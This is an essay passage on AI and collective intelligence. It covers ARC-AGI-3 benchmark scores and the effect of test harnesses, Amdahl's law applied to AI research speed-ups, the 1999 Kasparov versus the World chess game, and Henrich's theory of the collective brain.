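The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If that figure is 10, a system that takes 20 moves gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4 percent. Slightly beating the human figure earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, and an uncompleted level earns nothing. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of moves.

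This leaves little room for luck. When the designers tested the games, they aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If the limit on moves allows about five attempts, a random player has roughly one chance in 2,000 of completing such a level. More careful search does better. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58 percent.

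The test prevents brute-force search in the game itself but allows any amount of search in the model's own reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score penalises exploration heavily, because a move made to find out what a key does counts as much as a blunder. Thinking between moves doesn't count against the score, and *ARC-AGI-3* specifies that this includes retries inside the model and calls to its tools. A model that has worked out the rules can therefore try thousands of plans in its reasoning before pressing a key.

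### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

The scores below are all from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at release in March | standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |

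TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different software. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large rise.

OpenAI had already found how much the software mattered when it tested Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves from the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

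ARC Prize also tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before answering, so readers can compare extra thinking with better memory.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting made almost no difference with the adapter, but raising it from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard harness. Much of that extra thinking probably went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The standard harness at maximum reasoning still scored 34 points below the adapter with no reasoning, so on these games, remembering what had happened helped more than thinking longer. More thinking does not reliably help, as the low setting oddly scored worse than no reasoning.

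The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast on the games that both versions solved, and they used about half as much text. They were still expensive. If the $18,817 cost of the best run covered one attempt at each of the 55 games, each attempt cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

### Whether Astra understood the games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and on average it used about half the human number. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could solve the games.

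A system that tried moves at random could not do this. Astra also recorded rules, positions and plans in its notes, using a compact shorthand that it made up during play. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra learned the rules from a limited number of moves and then used a computer's speed to search for a plan.

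Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of the world like these. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but says the main question is how robust this ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can verify the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games can't show whether he is right, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal.

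Another doubt is whether Astra had practised on similar games before the test. The designers believe that developers' models had seen so many puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose, that the tests no longer required much adaptation. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it correctly matched numbers to colours in ARC's own code, which nobody had given it. A developer could likewise have a model practise on thousands of computer-generated games similar to ARC-AGI-3. The model would then need few moves in a new game because of that practice, which Chollet's formula would count as part of what the model started with. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI did this with Astra. The private games differ from the public ones, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

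It is also unclear which ability had been holding the models back. Models receive the games as grids of numbers, and the subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results on the test to perception instead of planning. The test's designers had concluded that perception was not the limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game when researchers gave it a specially built harness. But it scored 0 on another game with and without that harness, so one game is a weak basis for a conclusion about all of them. If a model cannot see which cells form an object, thinking faster will not help it.

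In a February 2026 post, included in a forum thread with a comment by intenex, Chollet predicted that models would master the test in "about one year", or sooner if companies trained for it directly. After Astra's score, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

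These positions are compatible. The result is hard to explain as brute-force search and is good evidence that Astra can learn the rules of a small, orderly world from little experience. It is still unknown how well Astra would learn in a disorderly one.

### Thinking a thousand times faster

Even when faster thinking doesn't improve an answer, it can produce the same answer sooner, but only to the extent that thinking is what takes the time.

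Consider a project that takes 100 days, of which 90 go into thinking and ten into waiting for a delivery. If everyone thinks 1,000 times faster, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the delivery still takes ten days. The whole project is then about 9.9 times faster. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

where s is the share of the time that cannot be shortened and k is how much faster the rest becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s at 0.1, even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than ten times faster.

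Yudkowsky used a similar thought experiment against Chollet, who had claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers in a simulation where they thought 1,000 times faster and could use computers but not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster. By the formula, this implies that the work that doesn't speed up took about 2 percent of the original time, or roughly two days of a 100-day project.

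He also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers by at most a factor of five. A factor of five would mean that researchers spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for computers, but if they spend 98 percent of it thinking, at most 2 percent is left for waiting. Both guesses can be close to the truth only if people change how they divide their time. Yudkowsky expected the accelerated researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and people with faster computers might run more experiments and think less about each one. The formula works best for a project whose steps stay the same, and it can underestimate the gain when people find ways around the slow part.

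Neither guess is based on measurement. But Chollet's claim is true only if thinking much faster would help little, and that is hard to believe for work that is mostly reading, programming and deciding what to try next.

### Faster research tasks and overall progress

AI companies are now running a real version of this experiment by using their own models to build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how far this has gone. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that its systems did 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

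Neither figure measures overall speed. If writing code had taken 40 percent of the staff's time, and AI removed four-fifths of that, the work overall would be only about 1.5 times faster. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and now took no time, the remaining 74 percent would limit the gain to about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller if people have to check the results. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't make real work more productive, and that GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

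Training is one slow step. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If a company took a year to produce each new model and spent three months on training, doing everything else instantly would make it at most four times faster. The company could partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much these methods can help.

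To show how much faster researchers could matter, Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times slower. That is likely, but making researchers ten times faster could have a much smaller effect, because it wouldn't shorten the time they spend waiting. If half of a 100-day project is thinking and half is waiting, thinking ten times slower makes the project last 550 days, which is 5.5 times as long. Thinking ten times faster cuts it only to 55 days, and further speedups could save at most another 5 days.

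Their stronger argument is that the gains could build on one another, because better AI systems would do the research that leads to still better ones. But each discovery also tends to make the next one harder. Chan and colleagues represent the balance between these effects with a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because improvements add research capacity faster than the work gets harder, and fades if r is below 1. They cite a study of three areas of AI research that found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Assuming full automation and no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

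Much depends on the assumption about bottlenecks. Researchers need computers to run experiments as well as time to think of them. According to the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion of this kind if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. They consider it unclear whether experiments do have to grow this way. They also conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for such an explosion, although newer systems were probably getting close. The companies' figures therefore show that AI can take over many research tasks, but they do not yet show that overall progress has become many times faster.

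### When speed can replace efficient learning

Paul, the slow learner in the card-game example, needed 1,000 practice games to reach the level that Nadia reached in ten. If he is a machine that can play 1,000 games a second, his inefficiency hardly matters to anyone who only wants a good card player. The same was true of AlphaGo Zero, whose practice required only computer time.

Now suppose each round of practice is a negotiation with a customer that lasts a week. Nadia will be good at it in ten weeks, and Paul will need about 19 years. Making him think faster won't help, because each negotiation will still take a week. Running many copies of him would help if the copies could share what they learned, but the company would need 1,000 customers willing to negotiate with a beginner.

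Paul's best hope is to practise on simulated customers. Someone would first have to find out how real customers behave, because a bad simulation would teach him tactics that may not work on them. If engineers build the simulation, they do the efficient learning and Paul only has to practise quickly. If he has to build it himself, he must learn how customers behave from a few real negotiations, and he lacks that ability. Astra managed this step in the maze with the patrols, where the rule never changed and a few dozen moves could reveal it. Customers are harder to learn about because they change their minds, and some will have negotiated with Paul before.

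## The view that a group is no more intelligent than its best members

Adding people to a project, like speeding up a machine, increases how much thinking gets done without improving anyone's thoughts. Some writers on AI conclude that large groups owe their achievements to size and organisation, and that on some problems a group thinks no better than its ablest member. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

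1. Civilisations and large companies achieve things that no individual could.
2. Achievement reflects more than intelligence. It also depends on how many people work, how long they have, what tools they use and what knowledge they inherit.
3. Some problems have to be understood by one mind. On these, adding people barely raises a group's performance above that of its ablest member.
4. Therefore, collective achievement does not show that a group is more intelligent than its best member.

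Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and they already support the conclusion as worded, because a result with several possible causes does not show which one produced it. The stronger claim that groups really are no more intelligent than their best members also depends on premise 3 and on an unstated assumption that problems of this kind are the ones that measure intelligence.

### Go and aircraft design

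The fullest statement of premise 3 is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety. It responds to the claim that corporations are already superintelligent. In its example, a company the size of Microsoft has to play Go in 2010. The company could let the strongest player on its staff choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

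Boeing's engineers, however, can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could alone, because they can divide the work. The same is true of designing a smartphone.

Arbital considers business strategy more like Go than like aircraft design. It argues that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executives. Companies also have no basic speed advantage over their employees, because adding people does not speed up the steps of a serial task.

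The Go example depends on its date, 2010, because in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The company became superhuman at Go by turning the game into an engineering project that its staff could divide up. A defender of the argument can reply that the program played the moves and that premise 2 sets tools aside, but the staff built this tool themselves, and building it took intelligence. The example therefore shows a limit on what a group can do when people have to choose the moves themselves, which is narrower than a limit on what a group can work out.

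### Keeping the best idea

Even when a problem can't be divided, a group can ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Suppose the quality of each person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the group always recognises the best idea, its results look like this:

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
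| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

Going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only 11 points. One exceptional person whose ideas averaged 150 would match the thousand. Supporters of the argument have this pattern in mind when they say that a crowd is a poor substitute for a genius.

The table also counts against premise 3. All the people in it are equally able, so the best member working alone averages 100, and a group of ten does much better. One member could match a group of 1,000 by having 1,000 independent ideas, just as a model can try a problem 60 times, but few people have that many ideas on any subject.

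The table is based on two generous assumptions. One is that people's ideas are independent, although colleagues who trained together tend to think of the same things. If half the variance in quality came from something everyone shared, the best of 1,000 ideas would average about 134 instead of 149.

The other is that somebody recognises the best idea. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be very strong. If a member of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the company's experts might well have rejected it. A group's choices can be only as good as the judgement of whoever makes them, unless the group has a way to test ideas. A successful test flight, for example, can lead a group to adopt a rocket design that few of its members believed in.

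### A chess game against thousands of people

Supporters of the argument often cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, beat a team that anyone with an internet connection could join. Microsoft ran the game on its MSN website from 21 June to 22 October. Kasparov played White, and the World Team chose Black's moves by vote.

Every other day at 3 p.m. New York time, the site published Kasparov's move along with recommendations from four coaches. People voted until nine the next morning, and the move with the most votes was played (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). The coaches were Étienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). Kasparov said the organisers had picked coaches who were not famous enough for the public to follow them on name alone.

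Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, many of them weak players. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

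Krush connected these analysts with the voters. She had found a new tenth move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns. She checked it with her trainers, posted it on the bulletin board and e-mailed Pähtz about it, and it narrowly won the vote. Kasparov called it a great move. From then on Krush kept a public analysis tree, a record of possible moves, the best replies to them and the arguments for each. It saved people from repeating one another's work and drew in stronger players. The grandmaster Jon Speelman proposed the 15th move. Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was going on, persuaded her to look again at the move the team played next. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

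The organisation began to fail on move 51, when voters narrowly rejected the bulletin board's choice and some people claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible, so team member Martin Sims showed that he could supply 5 percent of the votes for a move by himself. Bean explains in *Chess Dispute* that voters by then needed only a valid e-mail address.

The position was a draw until move 54, when the team pushed a pawn instead of making a queen move that would have saved the game. Krush had recommended the pawn move, and Bacrot the queen move. Even then, the win was so many moves deep that Kasparov did not find it in his first analysis after the game. On move 58, an e-mail delay kept Krush's advice off the site, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Some voters protested by voting to give away the queen on the next move, and Microsoft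 threw out the result. After Kasparov's 62nd move, 51 percent voted to resign.

### Two readings of the game

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky stresses that Kasparov beat opponents who together had thousands of times as much brain matter as he did. He thinks people think together poorly because speech carries so little information between brains, so one person with slightly more talent and practice can beat a thousand others.

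Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World* treats the same game as a success for the crowd. Nielsen thinks the World Team played better than any of its members could have, and arguably better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov said that he often couldn't tell who was winning and that the game took more effort than any other in his career.

Yudkowsky's count of brains is misleading, because the game was closer to a small team against a larger one. Most voters chose among the coaches' suggestions, so their side's analysis came from a few dozen people at most. *Games*, a newspaper column from early September (Speelman, 1999), reports that Kasparov had two assistants, Yuri Dokhoian and Boris Alterman, and several computers, and that by then they had spent more than 100 hours on the game.

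Kasparov could also read much of his opponents' thinking, because the bulletin board and the analysis tree were public. After the game he confirmed that he had followed the discussion to his advantage, though he presumably could not see the e-mails between Krush, her trainers and Khalifman. Reading the other side's plans is a large advantage, so the defeat is weaker evidence about the quality of the team's ideas than it seems. But this exposure was also a disadvantage of being a crowd, since thousands of strangers, unlike a single player, have to work out their moves where anyone can look.

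A more basic problem is that Kasparov was not on the World Team, so his win does not test whether a group can be more intelligent than its best member. It shows that having more players did not make up for a gap in ability, but not whether the team played better than Khalifman, one of its strongest members, would have played alone.

The size of the gap gives some idea. A tournament player named Steven, commenting on Nielsen's essay, put Kasparov about 150 rating points above Khalifman and 300 to 400 above Krush. The standard formula for chess ratings is

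expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Against Kasparov, it gives Khalifman about 0.30 per game and Krush, at a gap of 350, about 0.12. A player who scores 0.30 will get a fair number of draws, so Khalifman alone might have reached a drawn position on move 53 too.

Steven also argues that the slow pace would have reduced Kasparov's great advantages, which were his preparation and his ability to calculate in his head. With a day per move, opponents can look up earlier games and move the pieces around on a board. Steven found players rated 1,000 points below him surprisingly hard to beat at that speed. He would even have bet on three ordinary grandmasters against Kasparov under these conditions, provided they analysed together, because he thought discussing ideas was so fruitful. He therefore credits a small group but denies that the thousands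 of voters added much.

Individual moves give evidence both for and against this view. On move 19, the group corrected some of its strongest members. People on the bulletin board found a flaw in the analysis from the Russian grandmasters' school to which Khalifman belonged, and the team played a different move. On move 54, Bacrot knew the right move and the group outvoted him, as Tom's group did on question 10. One game isn't enough to show which happens more often. A fair test would have been to give Khalifman the same positions, the same computers and a day per move, and then compare his choices with the team's, but nobody ran it.

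### Whether companies are superintelligent

This dispute is most practical when it is about companies, because if they are already more intelligent than people, they offer some evidence about how a superintelligent AI might behave. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many organisations are more intelligent than people and work to increase their intelligence by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.

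The post quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI. He reserves "superhuman" for something at least as good as people at nearly every skill, including composing music and proving theorems. An oil company can drill wells better than anyone, but it usually isn't the best at writing novels. It is also made up of people, whose skulls limit the size of their brains.

The author replies that only skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that its computers are part of it too. Counting the computers is reasonable, at least if a person with a computer gets the same credit. But counting only the relevant skills is too lenient. By that standard, a calculator would be highly intelligent, because its only purpose is arithmetic. A better answer to Muehlhauser is that a company can hire a novelist. The company would then be more versatile than its other employees,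 but only about as good at writing novels as the novelist.

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, makes a fuller case for groups. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could, because each specialises. People can also teach one another things that would take much longer to discover alone, reject one another's bad suggestions, and average their estimates so that random errors cancel. The page cites seven experiments, the earliest from 1924, in which groups mostly did better than individuals.

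The therapists' only advantage is their number, which premise 2 already covers, and the hospital's is breadth. Rejecting bad suggestions challenges premise 3 more strongly, because it can improve the answer to a single, undivided problem. But AI Impacts mainly claims that groups outperform individuals of similar average ability, which a group can do without matching its best member.

A comment below the page argues that corporations cannot be superintelligent because they are not "instrumentally efficient". An agent is efficient in this sense if nobody can point to a better way for it to reach its goals. A strong chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary person, who should assume they have missed something if its move looks odd. Nobody defers to companies in this way. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had considered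 a mistake for years. These investors saw the mistake but could not profit from correcting it, so it lasted.

According to the reply, companies are indeed inefficient compared with the best other human institutions, such as markets, but an agent is only efficient or inefficient relative to a particular critic. Individuals fail this test of efficiency too. Someone could surely have improved on many of Einstein's decisions, yet he was still more intelligent than most of his critics. The share-price example compares a company with everyone who trades its shares, but showing that the company is less intelligent than its best employee would require comparing it with that employee.

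Arbital makes that comparison but gives no measurements. With 10,000 employees, somebody will have opposed almost any decision that turns out badly, and afterward that person looks like the company's best strategist. A fair study would have to choose the employee and record their advice before anyone knew the results.

Bad strategy can come from conflicting aims as well as from poor thinking. Arbital itself observes that an executive may pass up profits for fear of personal liability, and that executives are sometimes lazy when competitors threaten the company. In such cases the people in charge may know what would be best for the company but prefer something else, and a group of geniuses could have the same conflict.

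### Winning by definition

The argument may be circular. If "intelligence" means only the part of problem-solving that people can't divide, then a group can never gain intelligence by dividing work, whatever it achieves. Yet if one engineer designed an entire airliner alone, people would take it as proof of extraordinary intelligence, even though the work could have been divided.

Supporters have a good reply, similar to Chollet's point about chess, that the same achievement can be strong evidence of general ability in a person but weak evidence of it in a group. Someone who could design an airliner alone would probably be very good at many other difficult things. A company that designs one has shown only that it can design airliners, and it may be hopeless at tasks it hasn't been organised to do. This reply doesn't depend on a special definition of intelligence, but it supports only the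 modest form of the conclusion, because it weakens the evidence that groups are more intelligent without providing evidence that they aren't.

Premise 3 also needs a way to tell in advance which problems a single mind has to understand. The World Team divided up the work of choosing its moves, even though chess looks like such a problem. Different people examined different replies, and their results went into Krush's tree. Somebody still had to judge the position at the end of each line, and on move 54 that judgement failed. If supporters of the argument explain every group success by saying that the problem must have been divisible, no result could count against them.

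Whether a group can be more intelligent than its best member depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define it as success across many environments. Suppose one doctor is excellent at surgery and poor at psychiatry, and another is the reverse. A clinic that always sends patients to the right doctor succeeds in more environments than either doctor alone, so it scores higher, even though neither doctor has improved. By this definition, specialisation alone can make a group more intelligent than its best member. Someone who cares only about the hardest single problem would say that the clinic has gained nothing.

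In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky writes that it makes little difference whether one imagines a system as a hundred agents or as one, so long as it pursues its goals coherently. He therefore does not rely on a definition that excludes groups. He objects that people communicate too slowly to work together this coherently. This makes premise 3 a claim about how people happen to work together, and better organisation could make it less true.

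Before the Kasparov match, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov played an internet game against the World and won easily. Nielsen attributes the World's stronger play against Kasparov to the coaches, the bulletin board and Krush's tree. The two games had different opponents and different voters, so the comparison is loose. But if he is right, the later crowd played better mainly because it had a better way of finding and using what its strongest members knew.

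## The view that intelligence belongs to the group

The World Team's strongest players had learned nearly everything they knew about chess from other people, and so had Garry Kasparov. Some researchers think that most of a person's ability comes from other people in this way. Even when someone solves a problem alone, these researchers give much of the credit to the population that person learned from. People who compare a group with its best member assume instead that the member's ability is his or her own.

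Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist in London and New York, have developed this view in the most detail. They describe a society as a "collective brain" that, through social learning and exchange, builds up more knowledge than any member could work out alone.

### What one person inherits

Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out in *What Makes Us Smart?* that a schoolchild who has learned about zero, fractions and equations can solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the smartest people in earlier societies. The child can do this without a better brain because other people spent thousands of years developing these tools for thinking.

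Henrich's other main example is European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, they often could not find food or make clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Their failure suggests that general cleverness was a poor substitute for local knowledge. It doesn't show what one of them could have worked out in a lifetime, because they had to learn in an emergency.

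Henrich and Muthukrishna apply the same reasoning to IQ. Scores in rural American towns rose sharply in the early 20th century, when new schools, roads and railways connected them to the rest of the country. Better food and health may also have contributed. They also suspect that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others partly because modern societies reward and teach a particular set of skills. If so, the general factor in people is partly a product of culture.

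### Copying, combining and choosing

A collective brain has to retain knowledge, produce new variants of it and spread the better ones. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that this process can produce complex designs without a designer, much as natural selection does.

Keeping knowledge requires faithful copying. If a technique has ten steps and a learner copies each one correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is about 90 percent. Having more learners also helps. If five people learn the technique independently at 95 percent per step, the chance that at least one gets everything right is 99 percent. Whether the next generation can then learn from that person depends on how well connected people are. A learner who can watch several teachers may also notice where one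 of them goes wrong.

New variants come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. *The origins of human cumulative culture* compares the Hadza, hunter-gatherers with an unusually simple toolkit, with the chimpanzees of the Taï forest. The Hadza have 39 tools made from 92 parts in all, including arrows that use up to nine materials, while the chimpanzees have 16 tools made from 30 parts. Sixteen tools can form 120 pairs, but 39 can form 741, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the toolkit. Most pairs are useless, and people can combine only ideas they have encountered. A larger population has more ideas, and more contact between people brings more of those ideas together.

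The third part is selection. People tend to copy those who are skilled, successful or admired, and a larger population gives them more people to choose from. Copying them is an unreliable way to pick out useful habits, because a learner who can't tell which of a good hunter's habits matter may copy all of them. It can still work over many generations if useful habits bring success slightly more often than useless ones.

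### Making cassava safe to eat

Bitter cassava, a root eaten in much of the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

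Boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who did only that would seem to have saved days of work without doing any harm. The remaining poison does its damage over years, which makes the cause very hard to notice. Amazonian cooks were using their technique long before chemists identified cyanide in the 18th century, so they could not have known what it removed. Those who copied the steps that seemed pointless were safer than anyone who skipped them. Portuguese traders later took cassava to Africa without the technique, and Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

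The example shows that a population can have a solution that none of its members could explain. Someone may still have thought about the technique and added a step for a good reason or a mistaken one. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which solutions also accumulated through selective copying, even though the participants didn't understand why the solutions worked.

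### How a population could lose skills

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which a population can lose skills even though nobody in it becomes less able. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of them.

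Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long upper tail. The average change in skill per generation is then

change = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. β measures how widely the learners' results vary, and α is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill. The first part of the formula gives how far the best of N learners is likely to exceed the most common result. Subtracting α accounts for the skill the next generation loses when it copies that learner.

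Suppose β is 1, and α is 4 for making a simple spear and 7 for making a fishing net:

| People learning from one another | Change in spear-making | Change in net-making |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

A population of 1,000 gets better at making both spears and nets. If rising seas cut off 100 of them, their spears keep improving, but their nets get worse each generation. With these numbers, it takes about 616 people to keep net-making from declining. A cruder net would probably be easier to copy, so the decline should eventually stop at a level that 100 people can maintain.

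Each extra person adds less than the one before, as when a group keeps the best of many ideas. A group that chooses once gains little from its size, but here the gain or loss recurs in every generation, so a small difference can eventually decide whether a skill survives. The model assumes that everyone can identify and learn from the most skilled person. Individual talent still matters because all progress comes from the best learner, but that learner starts from what the previous generation knew.

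### The evidence from Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some of their technology. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. About 3,500 years ago, bone tools disappeared from the record. The Tasmanians may have used some of these tools to make warm clothing, which they also lacked when Europeans met them. Their basic stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model's prediction that simple skills can survive or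 improve while complex ones decline.

Other parts of the evidence are less certain. Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian record about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich takes as a sign that people had stopped fishing. But he reports Bassett's suggestion that the bones came from the guts of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the later record while fish bones do not, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing. He also acknowledges that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the tools they lacked, so the comparison with Australia can't show how much they lost.

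In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks challenged this explanation. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they concluded that there are no data to support the claim that population size directly affects the rate of innovation. They also found that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the predictions of models like Henrich's.

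The bone tools are good evidence that a technology disappeared, but much weaker evidence that isolation caused the loss. People can also stop making a tool because they no longer need it. Tasmania is a single case, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Comparisons of many populations avoid this problem. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Oceania which found that islands with larger populations and more contact with other islands had more tools, and more complex ones. But an island with plentiful food could support both more people and more kinds of tools, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause either.

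### Experiments with knots and remedies

In the laboratory, researchers can vary contact between people while keeping everything else the same. In experiments that Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published in 2014, each generation of participants learned from the one before. Some could learn from five members of the previous generation, and others from only one.

One task was to recreate a complicated picture with image-editing software. After ten generations, the worst participant with five teachers did better than the best participant with one. Those with five teachers copied the best of them but also took elements from others who had got a particular part right. The other task was tying rock-climbing knots, and the first generation were trained experts. Skill declined faster, and to a lower level, among people who had only one teacher.

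These experiments are better evidence than the Tasmanian case that contact can preserve and improve skills, at least for tasks that are hard to work out alone. But they compared well-connected learners with poorly connected ones. They did not test whether one person who practised for as long as all ten generations combined could have learned the software just as well.

Groups sometimes do better when their members have less contact with each other. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes another experiment, in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups to find the best combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Partly connected groups were better at finding effective combinations than fully connected ones. When everyone can see everyone else's results, people tend to adopt the first good solution, and they may drop a different approach that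 starts badly before it has time to improve.

Immigration offers a larger test outside the laboratory. The United States severely restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe in 1924. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patenting then fell by two-thirds in 36 fields where eastern Europeans had been active, and that patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62 percent. The second figure matters more here because it suggests that people already in the country became less inventive when fewer newcomers arrived. Other changes in those fields may explain part of the fall.

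### Inventing the same thing at the same time

If inventions are mostly new combinations of ideas already in circulation, several people should often invent the same thing at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus. Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have claims to the discovery of oxygen. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit.

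Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. They had both read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's book on the history of life, and had travelled widely among islands. In *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, Muthukrishna (2026) writes that the world would have learned about evolution from Wallace even if Darwin had never been born.

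That is probably true, but it means only that someone like Wallace could have replaced Darwin. Many other people had read Malthus without thinking of natural selection. The books both men had read explain why the discovery was possible by the 1850s, but individual ability, interests and experience help explain who made it.

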